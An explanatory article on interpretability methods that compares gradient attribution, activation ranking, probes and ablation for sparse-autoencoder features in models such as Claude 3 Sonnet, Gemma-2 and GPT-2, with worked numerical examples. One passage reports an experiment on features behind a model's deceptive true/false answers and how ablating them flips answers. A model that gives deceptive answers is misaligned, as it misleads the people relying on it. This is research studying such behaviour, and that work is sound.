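Two features in different layers normally have neurons between them, so their relation is nonlinear. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a different kind of sparse network. An SAE reconstructs the model's activity at one place, whereas a transcoder uses the input to a layer of neurons to predict that layer's output as a sum of a few features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a replacement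 model. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* had already used SAEs and transcoders in GPT-2 small to make part of the computation strictly linear.

Attention and normalisation are the two nonlinear operations that remain between the features. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both for the prompt they are studying. Each attention head keeps the weights it gave to each token in the normal run, and each normalisation step divides by the same number as in that run. They also add back the transcoder's errors as constants, so that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

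With these changes, a feature's input before its threshold is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution, or edge, is

source feature's activation × weight from source to target

The weight is the slope of the target's input with respect to the source's activation. It is the same dot product, dᵢ · ∇L, with the target's input in place of L and a decoder vector for each layer the source writes to. If the features in between don't change, removing the source changes the target's input by exactly the weight times the source's activation. A threshold like the one for B in our example still determines whether the target becomes active, but it is applied after the contributions are added up.

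Each target needs its own backward pass, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while reducing the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20 per cent.

Freezing makes the arithmetic exact by leaving out some of the effects. In the earlier normalisation example, x was (3, 4), L was ten times the first coordinate divided by the vector's length, and ablating the feature that contributed (0, 4) had an effect of −4. Ordinary attribution lets the length vary, so the slope of L in the second coordinate is −0.96 and the attribution is 4 × (−0.96) = −3.84, close to the true effect. If we freeze the length at 5, L becomes twice the first coordinate and the attribution is zero. This is exact for the frozen model but misses all of the feature's effect in the original model.

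Freezing attention causes similar gaps. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to it. They found that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. Templeton and colleagues use an ordinary gradient, which passes through the attention weights, so their attribution includes an estimate of a feature's effects through those weights.

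### Testing the graphs in the original model

A graph describes the replacement model exactly, but the original model may work differently. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the transcoder in place of the neurons, without adding back its errors, the largest version for their 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. They chose prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so that easy cases didn't raise the score.

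They then tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph had one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although by the same logic the answer should have been 92. The researchers caution against reading too much into the exact digits.

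For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with an influence score that combines all the paths between two features, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This correlation compares only the order of the values, and the score ignores whether an influence is positive or negative. The result therefore concerns which features influence each other most, and can't confirm the size or direction of the effects.

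A similar test measured the change in the model's output probabilities after each ablation. The influence score predicted this change best, followed by the direct edge from the feature to the output, and then activation. The direct edge excludes a feature's effects through other features, so its second place suggests that much of the influence is indirect.

The most demanding test made the same change in both models and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation causes this, since a working normalisation step would rescale the activity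 after a change.

These tests favoured the graphs in some ways. The researchers froze the attention weights in the original model too, so the tests couldn't detect effects that depend on changes in attention. Freezing attention also makes an experiment nearly certain to confirm a direct edge, because both use the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is whether indirect effects match, such as when one feature excites a second, which excites a third.

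Many of the case studies also changed features by more than an ablation would. Setting a group of features to zero often had little effect on the prediction, so the researchers reversed the features' signs or multiplied them by larger negative numbers. In an example where the model had to complete the acronym "DAG", reversing one feature that promotes "A" as the second letter made only a minor difference to the output, but setting it to −5 times its normal activation had a clear effect. The researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Such experiments can show that a feature pushes the output in the predicted direction, but they don't measure how much it contributed to the original answer.

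Other researchers can now run similar experiments with *circuit-tracer*, a library for building attribution graphs on models with public weights. It also lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the library in May 2025. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have used Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, to publish replications and extensions of the work.

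## How closely did attribution match ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet?

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) compared attribution with ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet on two prompts. The experiment ablated every active feature, not just those with high attributions, so it could also reveal influential features that attribution missed. The correlation with ablation effects was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation.

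*Scaling Monosemanticity* also uses attribution to find features that contribute to the model's refusals of harmful requests, and to check that a feature for addition is involved when the model works through code that adds numbers.

### An earlier trial with athletes

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had described a test of the same formula on an 18-layer model. The prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the output was the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "golf". The researchers chose this contrast to avoid features that favour sports in general. At the token "Jordan", the feature with the highest attribution responded to words such as "layup" and "point guard". When they repeated the analysis with Babe Ruth and Serena Williams, the top features responded to baseball and tennis.

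Some features that respond to the ends of full names such as "John Cena" also had significant attributions for "Jordan" and "Ruth", but not for "Williams". The researchers guessed that the model had linked tennis to the first name Serena, but basketball and baseball to the full names. To test this, they replaced the surnames of a handful of athletes with "Smith". The model kept its prediction when the name feature's attribution had been low, and did worse when it had been high.

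This is some evidence that the attributions reflected real influence on the output. But changing a surname alters far more of the model's activity than a single feature, so the test can't show whether the size of an attribution is right. Anthropic asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and noted in the same issue that attribution patching "isn't always accurate".

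### The sentence about John

For the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, Templeton and colleagues used the smallest of their three SAEs, which has about 1 million features. They had chosen the middle layer because they expected it to contain abstract features. They named the features by looking at texts that activate them strongly.

Their first prompt was the sentence about John, and the output was the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". Attribution and ablation ranked the same two features highest. One responds when someone expresses a need for time alone, and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness, crying and grief, and was active on "John feels". The researchers concluded that the model had partly predicted John's mood by the middle layer, and that later layers would do more with what he said.

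The researchers also ranked the features by average activation over the prompt. Several features were strongly active on the start-of-sequence token, a marker at the beginning of the text, where their activity can't depend on anything John says. With those features excluded, the feature for the need to be alone again ranked first, followed by features for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". These last two represent the prompt's wording and carry little information about how John feels. Averaging also lowers the sadness feature's rank because that feature was active on only the last two words.

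### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

The second prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The model's answer was "Sacramento", the capital of California, which is correct. For the contrast, Templeton and colleagues chose "Albany", the capital of New York State, because it was the most likely alternative among capitals that are a single token. The output was therefore

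L = logit("Sacramento") − logit("Albany")

The five features with the largest ablation effects also had the five highest attributions, though in a different order. They represented Kobe Bryant, the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals. A person might answer the question by recalling that Bryant played for the Lakers, who play in Los Angeles, which is in California. The prompt never mentions the team, the city or the state, so the model had supplied these facts by the middle layer.

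It is less obvious why the capitals feature is on the list. Sacramento and Albany are both capitals, so a feature that raised the logit of every capital equally would have no effect on L. Later layers may combine it with the California feature to raise Sacramento's logit more than Albany's.

Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the highest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd, so a researcher reading through the features in order of activation would probably have stopped long before reaching them.

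These ranks also show that at least 162 features were active on the prompt. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 162 features would share 10 × 10/162 ≈ 0.6 features on average, so activation, with three matches, did better than chance but much worse than attribution.

Attribution and ablation agreed less below the top five features. Since the first five matched, the two that attribution missed must have been among the five ranked sixth to tenth by ablation effect. An overlap count doesn't show how far off attribution's rankings were for those two, because a feature ranked 11th by attribution counts as a miss just as much as one ranked 150th.

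### A second question about Bryant

A feature might rank highly because it relates to Bryant in general, even if it has little to do with the answer. To check for this, Templeton and colleagues tried the prompt "Fact: The biggest rival of the team for which Kobe Bryant played basketball ...". The expected answer was "Boston", the first word of "Boston Celtics".

The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features had the largest ablation effects on "Boston", followed by features related to sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had low ablation effects, which makes sense because naming the team's rival doesn't require knowing its city or state.

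The researchers introduced this as a check on attribution, but the results they describe are ablation effects. The check is therefore direct evidence that ablation distinguishes between two questions about the same person, but only indirect evidence that attribution does. It would be more convincing if the California feature was active on the second prompt, since an inactive feature could have been ruled out from its activation alone.

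### What a correlation of 0.81 leaves open

The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other can explain. Templeton and colleagues don't specify which type of correlation they used. If it was Pearson, attribution explains about 66 per cent (0.81²) of the variance in ablation effects, leaving about a third unexplained, while activation explains only about 1.4 per cent (0.12²). The unexplained third is unrelated to the SAE's error term, which contains a similar share of the variance in the model's activity.

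If the best-fitting straight line were used to predict each feature's ablation effect from its attribution, the typical error would be √(1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.59 times the standard deviation of the effects. Predictions from activation would have a typical error of 0.99 standard deviations, hardly better than guessing the average effect for every feature. Even with attribution, a particular feature's effect could still be well above or below the prediction.

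A few large effects can also dominate a correlation. Suppose nine features are active on a prompt, and eight of them have small attributions and small ablation effects, each either 1 or −1. Two features have each of the four possible combinations:

| Number of features | Attribution | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

Among the eight small features, attribution has the wrong sign for half, and its correlation with ablation is zero. Adding the ninth feature, for which attribution and ablation are both 6, raises the correlation to 0.80.

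The correlation can also be 0.80 when attribution is exactly right for every feature except the most influential one, which it misses completely. This happens if attribution equals the ablation effect for all eight small features, four at 1 and four at −1, while the ninth has an attribution of 0 and an ablation effect of 2.25.

For the Kobe prompt, the overlap of eight in ten makes the first pattern unlikely, since attribution found several of the influential features and not just one. The matching top five also rule out a false negative as large as the one in the second example, but moderately large false negatives could still explain the two misses. For the sentence about John, Templeton and colleagues mention only that the top two matched, so it is harder to tell how the other features contributed to the correlation.

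The correlation of 0.81 also doesn't show that the attributions were the right size, because correlation is unaffected by scale. To find out how far L would fall without the Lakers feature, a researcher has to ablate it.

### How far the result extends

The experiment included hundreds of features but only two prompts. All the features active at a given token share one gradient, so they are not independent tests of attribution. If that gradient poorly predicts the effect of larger changes, many of their attributions may be wrong at once. A third prompt would therefore have added more information than another hundred features on the same two prompts.

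Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example" because of how easy its features are to interpret. With some other baseline tokens (the word whose logit they subtract), attribution and ablation both brought up features broadly related to trivia questions or geographical locations. The researchers suspect that these features lead the model to name a city rather than continue with something uninformative, such as that the capital of Bryant's state is the capital of Bryant's state. Much of this influence cancels out when the baseline is "Albany", because it is also a city.

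The choice of example therefore weakens the evidence that features usually reveal such a neat chain of facts. Its effect on the 0.81 figure is less clear, because the two measures could agree just as well on features that are hard to interpret, or could agree less well on prompts that the researchers didn't present.

On some other prompts, the features that attribution and ablation identified mostly represented the words of the prompt or the coming output, with no interesting intermediate steps. The researchers suspect that most of the relevant computation on those prompts happened before or after the middle layer, and preliminary results from SAEs at other layers seemed to support this. But they measured the correlations between attribution and ablation only at the middle layer. Agreement might be worse in earlier layers, where a feature's influence passes through more nonlinear operations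 before it reaches the logits.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that the correlations confirmed earlier findings by Syed and colleagues that attribution is an efficient proxy for ablation. The earlier work estimated the effects of connections between parts of a model, so the Claude 3 Sonnet result added evidence that attribution also works for SAE features. The method worked well on two prompts in a large production model, which is too few to establish how often it does.

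The experiment is also difficult to repeat. The model was proprietary, and the paper does not give its size. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025, according to its *model deprecations*. Templeton and colleagues reposted the paper in May 2026, but its figures come from the original 2024 experiment. Evidence about other models has to come from later work, such as the tests by Guo and colleagues on four other pairs of a model and an SAE.

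## Why is activation a poor guide to influence?

A feature's attribution is its activation multiplied by the slope of the output along its decoder vector. Ranking features by activation ignores the slope, so it gives the right order only if the active features have similar slopes. In Claude 3 Sonnet the slopes evidently differed, since activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with ablation effects, compared with 0.81 for attribution.

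Slopes differ greatly in Guo and colleagues' example about the language of Turkey. From the gradient, they predicted that ablating the top-ranked feature would raise the log-probability of "Turkish" by 0.012 standard deviations, and that ablating the 23rd-ranked feature would raise it by 0.224. The measured increases were 0.015 and 0.201. The first ablation moved the model's activity four times as far, so the predicted effect per unit of distance was about 75 times larger for the 23rd feature. On another prompt, "Most people in Lebanon speak", the same two ablations moved the activity by similar distances, 19 and 15 units, but ablating the 23rd feature had about 150 times the effect on "Arabic".

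Some researchers rank features by how active they are on a single prompt, which ignores the model's output. Others look across many prompts for features whose activation correlates with a behaviour. This takes the output into account, but a feature can correlate with a behaviour without causing it, so removing the feature may change nothing.

### Removing the most active features

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested ranking features by activation size on SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions and answers. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an SAE at its ninth layer and kept only the questions the model answered correctly. For each question, they ranked the features once by average activation over the prompt and once by average attribution to the model's score for its own answer. They then set the top features to zero at every token and counted how many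 answers still matched exactly.

| Number of features removed | Answers still correct, ranked by activation | Answers still correct, ranked by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half the number active at the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the single feature with the highest attribution did more damage than removing the ten most active features. This is partly because the attribution ranking included only features that supported the answer. The activation ranking could also include features that worked against the answer, and removing those would help the model.

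Removing features from the bottom of either ranking left at least 98 per cent of the answers unchanged. A very low activation is therefore a good reason to dismiss a feature, unless its slope is very steep. Shu and colleagues ran the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction, which can itself harm a model. But if the reconstruction had caused most of the damage, the same damage would have appeared when they removed the bottom features.

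A second experiment tested whether the top features, besides supporting an answer, could produce one. While the model answered one question, the researchers replaced that question's top features with those from another question about the same SQuAD passage. When they replaced ten features, the model gave the other question's answer only 8.0 per cent of the time with features chosen by attribution and 4.6 per cent with features chosen by activation. With 30 features, the rates fell to 3.6 and 1.0 per cent, probably because replacing so many made the output less coherent.

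### Input features and output features

A strongly active feature can have little effect on the output if it mainly captures patterns in the text the model has read. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call these input features and distinguish them from output features, which mainly make particular next tokens more likely. They define a score for each role.

Both scores start with a list of 20 tokens for each feature. To make the list, the researchers pass the feature's decoder vector through the model's final normalisation and unembedding, much as when calculating logit weights, and keep the tokens with the highest values.

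The input score is calculated from 20 to 100 texts in which the feature is strongly active. Each text has a peak token, where the feature's activation is highest, and the score is the share of these peak tokens that are also on the feature's list. If the feature peaks on "primary" in 16 of 20 texts, and none of its other peak tokens are on the list, its input score is 0.8.

The output score comes from an intervention. The researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They find the token on the list that the model now ranks highest, and multiply its probability by a factor that shrinks as its rank gets worse. The output score is the increase in this product over the normal run.

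Two features of Gemma-2 illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When the researchers steered strongly with it on the prompt "She saw a", the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When they steered moderately with this feature, the model wrote about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

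Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

A feature with a low output score can still influence the model's output, because the score measures only whether the feature directly promotes its own tokens at an artificially high activation. The "primary" feature changed the text by making the model continue as if it had read "primary", without making the word itself more likely. Similarly, the California feature in Claude 3 Sonnet supported the answer "Sacramento", which it could do without promoting the word "California".

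For steering, however, directly promoting the right tokens is often what a researcher wants. Texts generated by steering with unselected features contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test favours the output score because both use the same list of tokens.

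AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each steered text on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2. Dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing with the benchmark's original SAE results of 0.191 and 0.140. Their unfiltered features already scored higher than those results, so selection accounts for only part of the gain. Prompting the model scored about 1.07 at both layers.

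A clear meaning isn't a reliable sign that a feature is useful for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on three models and compared how interpretable their features were with how well they steered. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from example texts and then predict which other texts would activate it, so the score depends entirely on activations. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

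Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5 per cent over selection by output score, and the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it can't show how meaning and influence are related across individual features.

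### What observation leaves open

Comparing activations across prompts is more careful than ranking them within a single prompt. Researchers may correlate a feature's activation with the model's success at a task, or compare its average activation on right and wrong answers. They may also fit a linear probe, a regression that predicts a property or output from the model's activity. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that simply choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal for steering across several methods and tasks.

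Guo and colleagues argue that this weakness is not specific to any one statistic. Suppose a model's activity is (0, 0) on one prompt and (2, 0) on another, and its output L is 0 and 2, respectively. Both L = x₁ and L = x₁ + 5x₂ fit these observations, because the second coordinate was zero both times. If we steer by adding 1 to the second coordinate, L stays the same under the first function and rises by 5 under the second. We could replace the 5 with any number, positive or negative, and the function would still fit. Therefore, no correlation, significance test or probe computed from these observations can predict even the direction of the effect.

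The same reasoning applies in more dimensions. Observations show how the output responds to changes in activity, but only in directions in which the activity varied. If an intervention moves the activity partly outside those directions, its effect could be anything, unless we know enough about the model to rule out the alternatives. If the model's weights are available, we know enough, because a backward pass gives the slope in every direction at once.

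In the median case in Guo and colleagues' experiments, more than 99.9 per cent of a steering vector's length lay outside the directions in which the observed activity varied. A high figure was to be expected, because they compared prompts in groups of at most 11. Such a group can vary in at most ten independent directions, while the smallest model's residual stream has 768 dimensions at each token, so almost any vector would lie mostly outside the group's range. With many more prompts the range would widen, but a probe could still give the wrong answer for other reasons.

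### Why a probe and a gradient disagree

Guo and colleagues compare attribution with the prediction of a probe. They fit a straight line that predicts the output from how far the activity at the last token extends along a feature's decoder vector. Multiplying the line's slope by the size of an intervention gives the change in output that the probe predicts. They prove that this change differs from the attribution by exactly three terms, each of which has a simple example.

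One term in the difference between the probe's slope and the gradient comes from curvature. Let L = x³, and suppose x is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. L is then also −1 or 1, so the probe's slope is 1, which is the average slope of L between the two points. The gradient is the slope of L at each point, which is 3 in both cases.

The second term comes from variables that the probe leaves out. Suppose the activity has two coordinates that are always equal, and L depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate fits L perfectly with a slope of 1, as if raising that coordinate by 1 would raise L by 1. But raising it has no effect, because the later layers don't use it. Its gradient is zero, so its attribution is zero too. Something similar can happen when an SAE spreads a concept over several features that tend to be active together, or when the same information is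 present at several tokens.

The last term arises because ablation removes a different amount on each prompt. Let L = x²/4, with x equal to 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. Where x = 2, the slope is 1 and ablation removes 2, so attribution predicts a fall of 2. Where x = 0, there is nothing to remove, so the average predicted fall is 1. The probe's line has a slope of 0.5 and the average amount removed is 1, which gives a fall of only 0.5. The probe's estimate is lower because it uses one slope for every prompt, while L is most sensitive on the prompts where ablation removes the most.

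In this last example, however, the probe is right about the ablation. L falls from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average drop of 0.5. Attribution gives twice the true effect because it assumes that the slope at x = 2 continues to zero. The three terms explain why a probe and attribution disagree, but only an intervention can show which is closer to the truth.

### Predictions against real interventions

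Guo and colleagues therefore compared both predictions with interventions in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, finding the last letter of a word and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test them. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in units of each task's standard deviation. They selected most of the tested features with FDFI, a statistical method that estimates how important each feature's activation is for predicting the output.

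For these features, the attribution per unit of steering was typically only 3 to 5 per cent of the probe's slope. Noise in the probe's estimates could produce such a gap, so the researchers simulated 20,000 datasets in which the two differed only because of noise. On all four models, the gap in the real data was larger than the gap in every simulation.

They then steered with another 380 combinations of feature and task, chosen because they had the largest probe slopes. The steps were very small, typically changing the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent. Attribution always had the right sign and almost exactly the right size, while the probe's slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large. Attribution was bound to succeed with such small steps. The probe's failure is more informative, because these features were the most important ones by its own measure.

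Ablation is a harder test, because it removes a feature completely. The researchers ablated FDFI's features one at a time, at every token but the first:

| Model | Correct sign, attribution | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with measured effect, attribution | Correlation with measured effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
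| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe did worse than a coin toss on sign because it predicted zero whenever a feature was inactive at the last token, and zero counted as wrong, so its low scores don't mean that it usually predicted the wrong sign. The correlations are a fairer comparison, and attribution still did much better on every model. Attribution's average error was also smaller, by a factor of about 2 on the Gemma models, 13 on GPT-2 and 36 on Llama. On the Gemma models, though, its correlation was about 0.6, so it predicted the direction of an effect much better than the size.

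A probe that uses activity from all the tokens avoids most of the false zeros. When Guo and colleagues averaged over the whole prompt, the share of cases in which the ablation left the probe's reading unchanged fell to 2 per cent or less. But using the wrong token was only part of the problem, because the averaged probe still overstated the effect. The attribution was typically between 6 and 30 per cent of the change the probe implied.

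Attribution became less accurate as the interventions grew. When the researchers steered by a feature's maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4 to 24 per cent of FDFI's features, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this happened for 65 to 74 per cent of them. Among the features with the largest probe slopes, the share at that strength was lower, at 39 to 60 per cent. Even then, attribution was nearly always closer to the measured effect than the probe was.

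### Choosing features to change

A researcher who only wants to find the most influential features can tolerate errors in the estimated size of their influence, as long as the order is right. Guo and colleagues tested the order on 28 combinations of model and task by checking whether each measure's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest response to steering. Picking at random among FDFI's candidates would succeed about three times. Attribution succeeded in all 28 cases when the steering steps were small, in 16 when they equalled the maximum activation, and in only 5 at five times the maximum. Neither FDFI's own ranking nor a ranking by the probe's slope ever succeeded more than four times.

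They also used each method to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated each set on prompts that had not been used to choose the attribution sets. In all 28 cases, the attribution sets had larger average effects than the sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the probe's slope. Ablating the attribution sets changed the log-probability by 0.3 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the model, while ablating the sets with the largest probe slopes changed it by less than 0.03.

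Two other methods did better. One was the difference in a feature's average activation between prompts with high and low outputs. Attribution beat it in 24 of the 28 cases, but the two were almost level on Gemma-2-2B. The other was FDFI, which attribution beat in 23 cases, although FDFI's sets had the larger average effect on Gemma-2-2B, by 0.21 standard deviations. Across all four models, attribution's average advantage over FDFI was 0.49, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.18 to 1.44, so the experiment doesn't establish that attribution is better in general.

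The comparison also favoured attribution, because the researchers chose the attribution-based sets to maximise the predicted effect of ablating the features together, which is very close to what they then measured. A larger effect isn't always better. Someone who wants to correct a single error without disturbing the rest of a model's behaviour may prefer a feature with a smaller, more specific effect.

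### Why the slope is not enough either

Slope alone was also a weak guide to influence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on deceptive answers, though it was better than choosing features at random. They ranked features by the average size of the slope of the logit difference between "True" and "False", without multiplying by activation. Ablating the top 16 features flipped 5.4 per cent of the answers, while ablating random features flipped 0.8 per cent.

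They also used another ranking that doesn't depend on activation, based on how closely each feature's decoder vector aligned with a truth probe, a direction in the model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. Ablating the top 16 features by alignment flipped 6.1 per cent of the answers. Only two of these features were also in the top 16 by slope.

The results improved when the selection took activation into account. A feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its alignment times its activation, and Tiwari and colleagues trained a set of weights to pick out the features that contributed most. Ablating 16 of these features flipped 17.6 per cent of the answers, almost as many as the 18.1 per cent flipped by removing the probe's whole direction. Only three of the 16 were also in the top 16 by alignment alone.

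A ranking by slope alone can include features that are inactive on the prompt, and ablating those changes nothing. Tiwari and colleagues also ignored the sign of the slopes, so their top 16 could include features that push the answer in opposite directions, and the effects of removing them together would partly cancel. They didn't test attribution, the product of activation and slope, so we can't tell from their experiment how it would have compared with their best selection.

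How far an ablation moved the activity didn't predict its effect either. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9 per cent of the length of the residual stream vector. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both alignment and slope took away only 5.7 per cent, but flipped about twice as many answers.

### When activation is the right measure

Activation is the right measure for finding out what a feature represents, because that depends on which texts the feature responds to and not on any particular output. To test whether a feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher checks whether it is active on texts about the bridge and inactive on others. Attribution would be misleading here, since it could be zero in a text about the bridge if the next word has nothing to do with bridges. For the same reason, activation is the natural choice for detecting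 whether a concept is present in a text, even if the model doesn't use the concept there.

Activation can narrow a search for influential features, because a researcher can skip features that are inactive throughout the prompt. Guo and colleagues consider activation statistics useful for finding candidates, as long as any claim about an intervention's effect rests on evidence about that intervention.

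Even describing a feature may require more than its activations, particularly in later layers. The feature that led Gemma-2 to write about hair had an input score of zero, which means that none of the tokens on which it was most active were among the tokens it promoted most. A researcher who named it only from the texts that activate it could easily miss its effect on the output.

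## When does attribution misjudge a feature?

Attribution equals the ablation effect only if the slope of the output stays constant as a feature's activation falls to zero. In the made-up model with four features, a sharp threshold and a sharp ceiling changed the slope. Real language models have smoother curves, but a feature may affect the logits through dozens of them.

### Saturation

An attention head scores each earlier token and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, the same calculation that turns logits into probabilities. The softmax is saturated when one score is so far above the rest that its weight is almost 1, and raising or lowering that score slightly then hardly changes the weight.

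Suppose a head at "feels" has only two words to choose from, "alone" with a score of 8 and "want" with a score of 2. The weight on "alone" is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + e²) = 0.998

Suppose also that a sadness feature supplies the whole score of 8, and that the head adds twice its weight on "alone" to L. The slope of the weight with respect to its score is weight × (1 − weight), or about 0.0025. Attribution predicts that removing the feature will lower the weight by 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02 and L by 0.04. Removing it actually lowers the score to zero and the weight to 0.119, so L falls by 1.76, more than 40 times the prediction.

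If the feature had supplied a score of 3 instead of 8, the weight would have been 0.731 and its slope 0.197. Attribution would have predicted a fall in L of 1.18, close to the true 1.22. The stronger feature has the larger ablation effect, but its attribution is a thirtieth of the weaker one's.

An attention weight near zero is also on a flat part of the curve. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, that is a rise of about 6.9, which brings the weight to roughly one half. The weight's initial slope predicts an increase of only 0.007 for the same rise. Ablation could cause such a rise by removing a feature that had kept the head from attending to a word.

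A typical neuron also has a flat region, where it outputs almost nothing because its input is strongly negative. If one feature contributes −5 to a neuron and the others contribute 2 in total, the input is −3 and the neuron is off. Removing the first feature would switch the neuron on, but the slope at −3 is close to zero, so attribution assigns this effect a value near zero.

### How AtP* corrects for saturated attention

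Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for such false negatives in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to supply "Spain" after a prompt that gave the city as Barcelona. They used activation patching to substitute values from a second prompt, about Beijing and China, and measured the change in the log-probability of "Spain".

The components included each attention head's query and key vectors. A head computes a query at the current token and a key at every token it can attend to, and their dot product determines the attention score. Kramár and colleagues ranked all the components by their true patching effects and again by attribution. Many keys and queries with large true effects ranked low by attribution. Patching many of these also changed an attention weight a lot, as one would expect if saturation had hidden their effects.

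For keys and queries, their improved method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weights exactly instead of using the slope of the softmax. It then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In our example, the weight on "alone" falls by 0.88. Multiplying this by 2, the slope of L with respect to the weight, gives the correct answer of 1.76. Calculating the new weights for all the keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes.

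AtP*'s correction applies to only one nonlinear step, the softmax that directly follows a key or query. An SAE feature in the residual stream instead contributes, through its decoder vector, to the keys and queries of many later heads and to later neurons. Some of its influence reaches a saturated head only after passing through other layers. Using AtP* on the model's own keys and queries therefore doesn't correct the attributions of its SAE features.

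### Cancellation

When a feature raises an output through one route and lowers it through another, a small error in estimating one effect can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a feature raises L by 10 through its direct contribution to the logits but also activates later neurons that lower L by 9, so its ablation effect is 1. If the gradient gives the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the attribution is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the ablation effect.

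If the gradient instead understated the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the attribution would be 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, nearly twice the true effect. Cancellation can therefore make an attribution too high or too low, but Kramár and colleagues were concerned with the false negatives.

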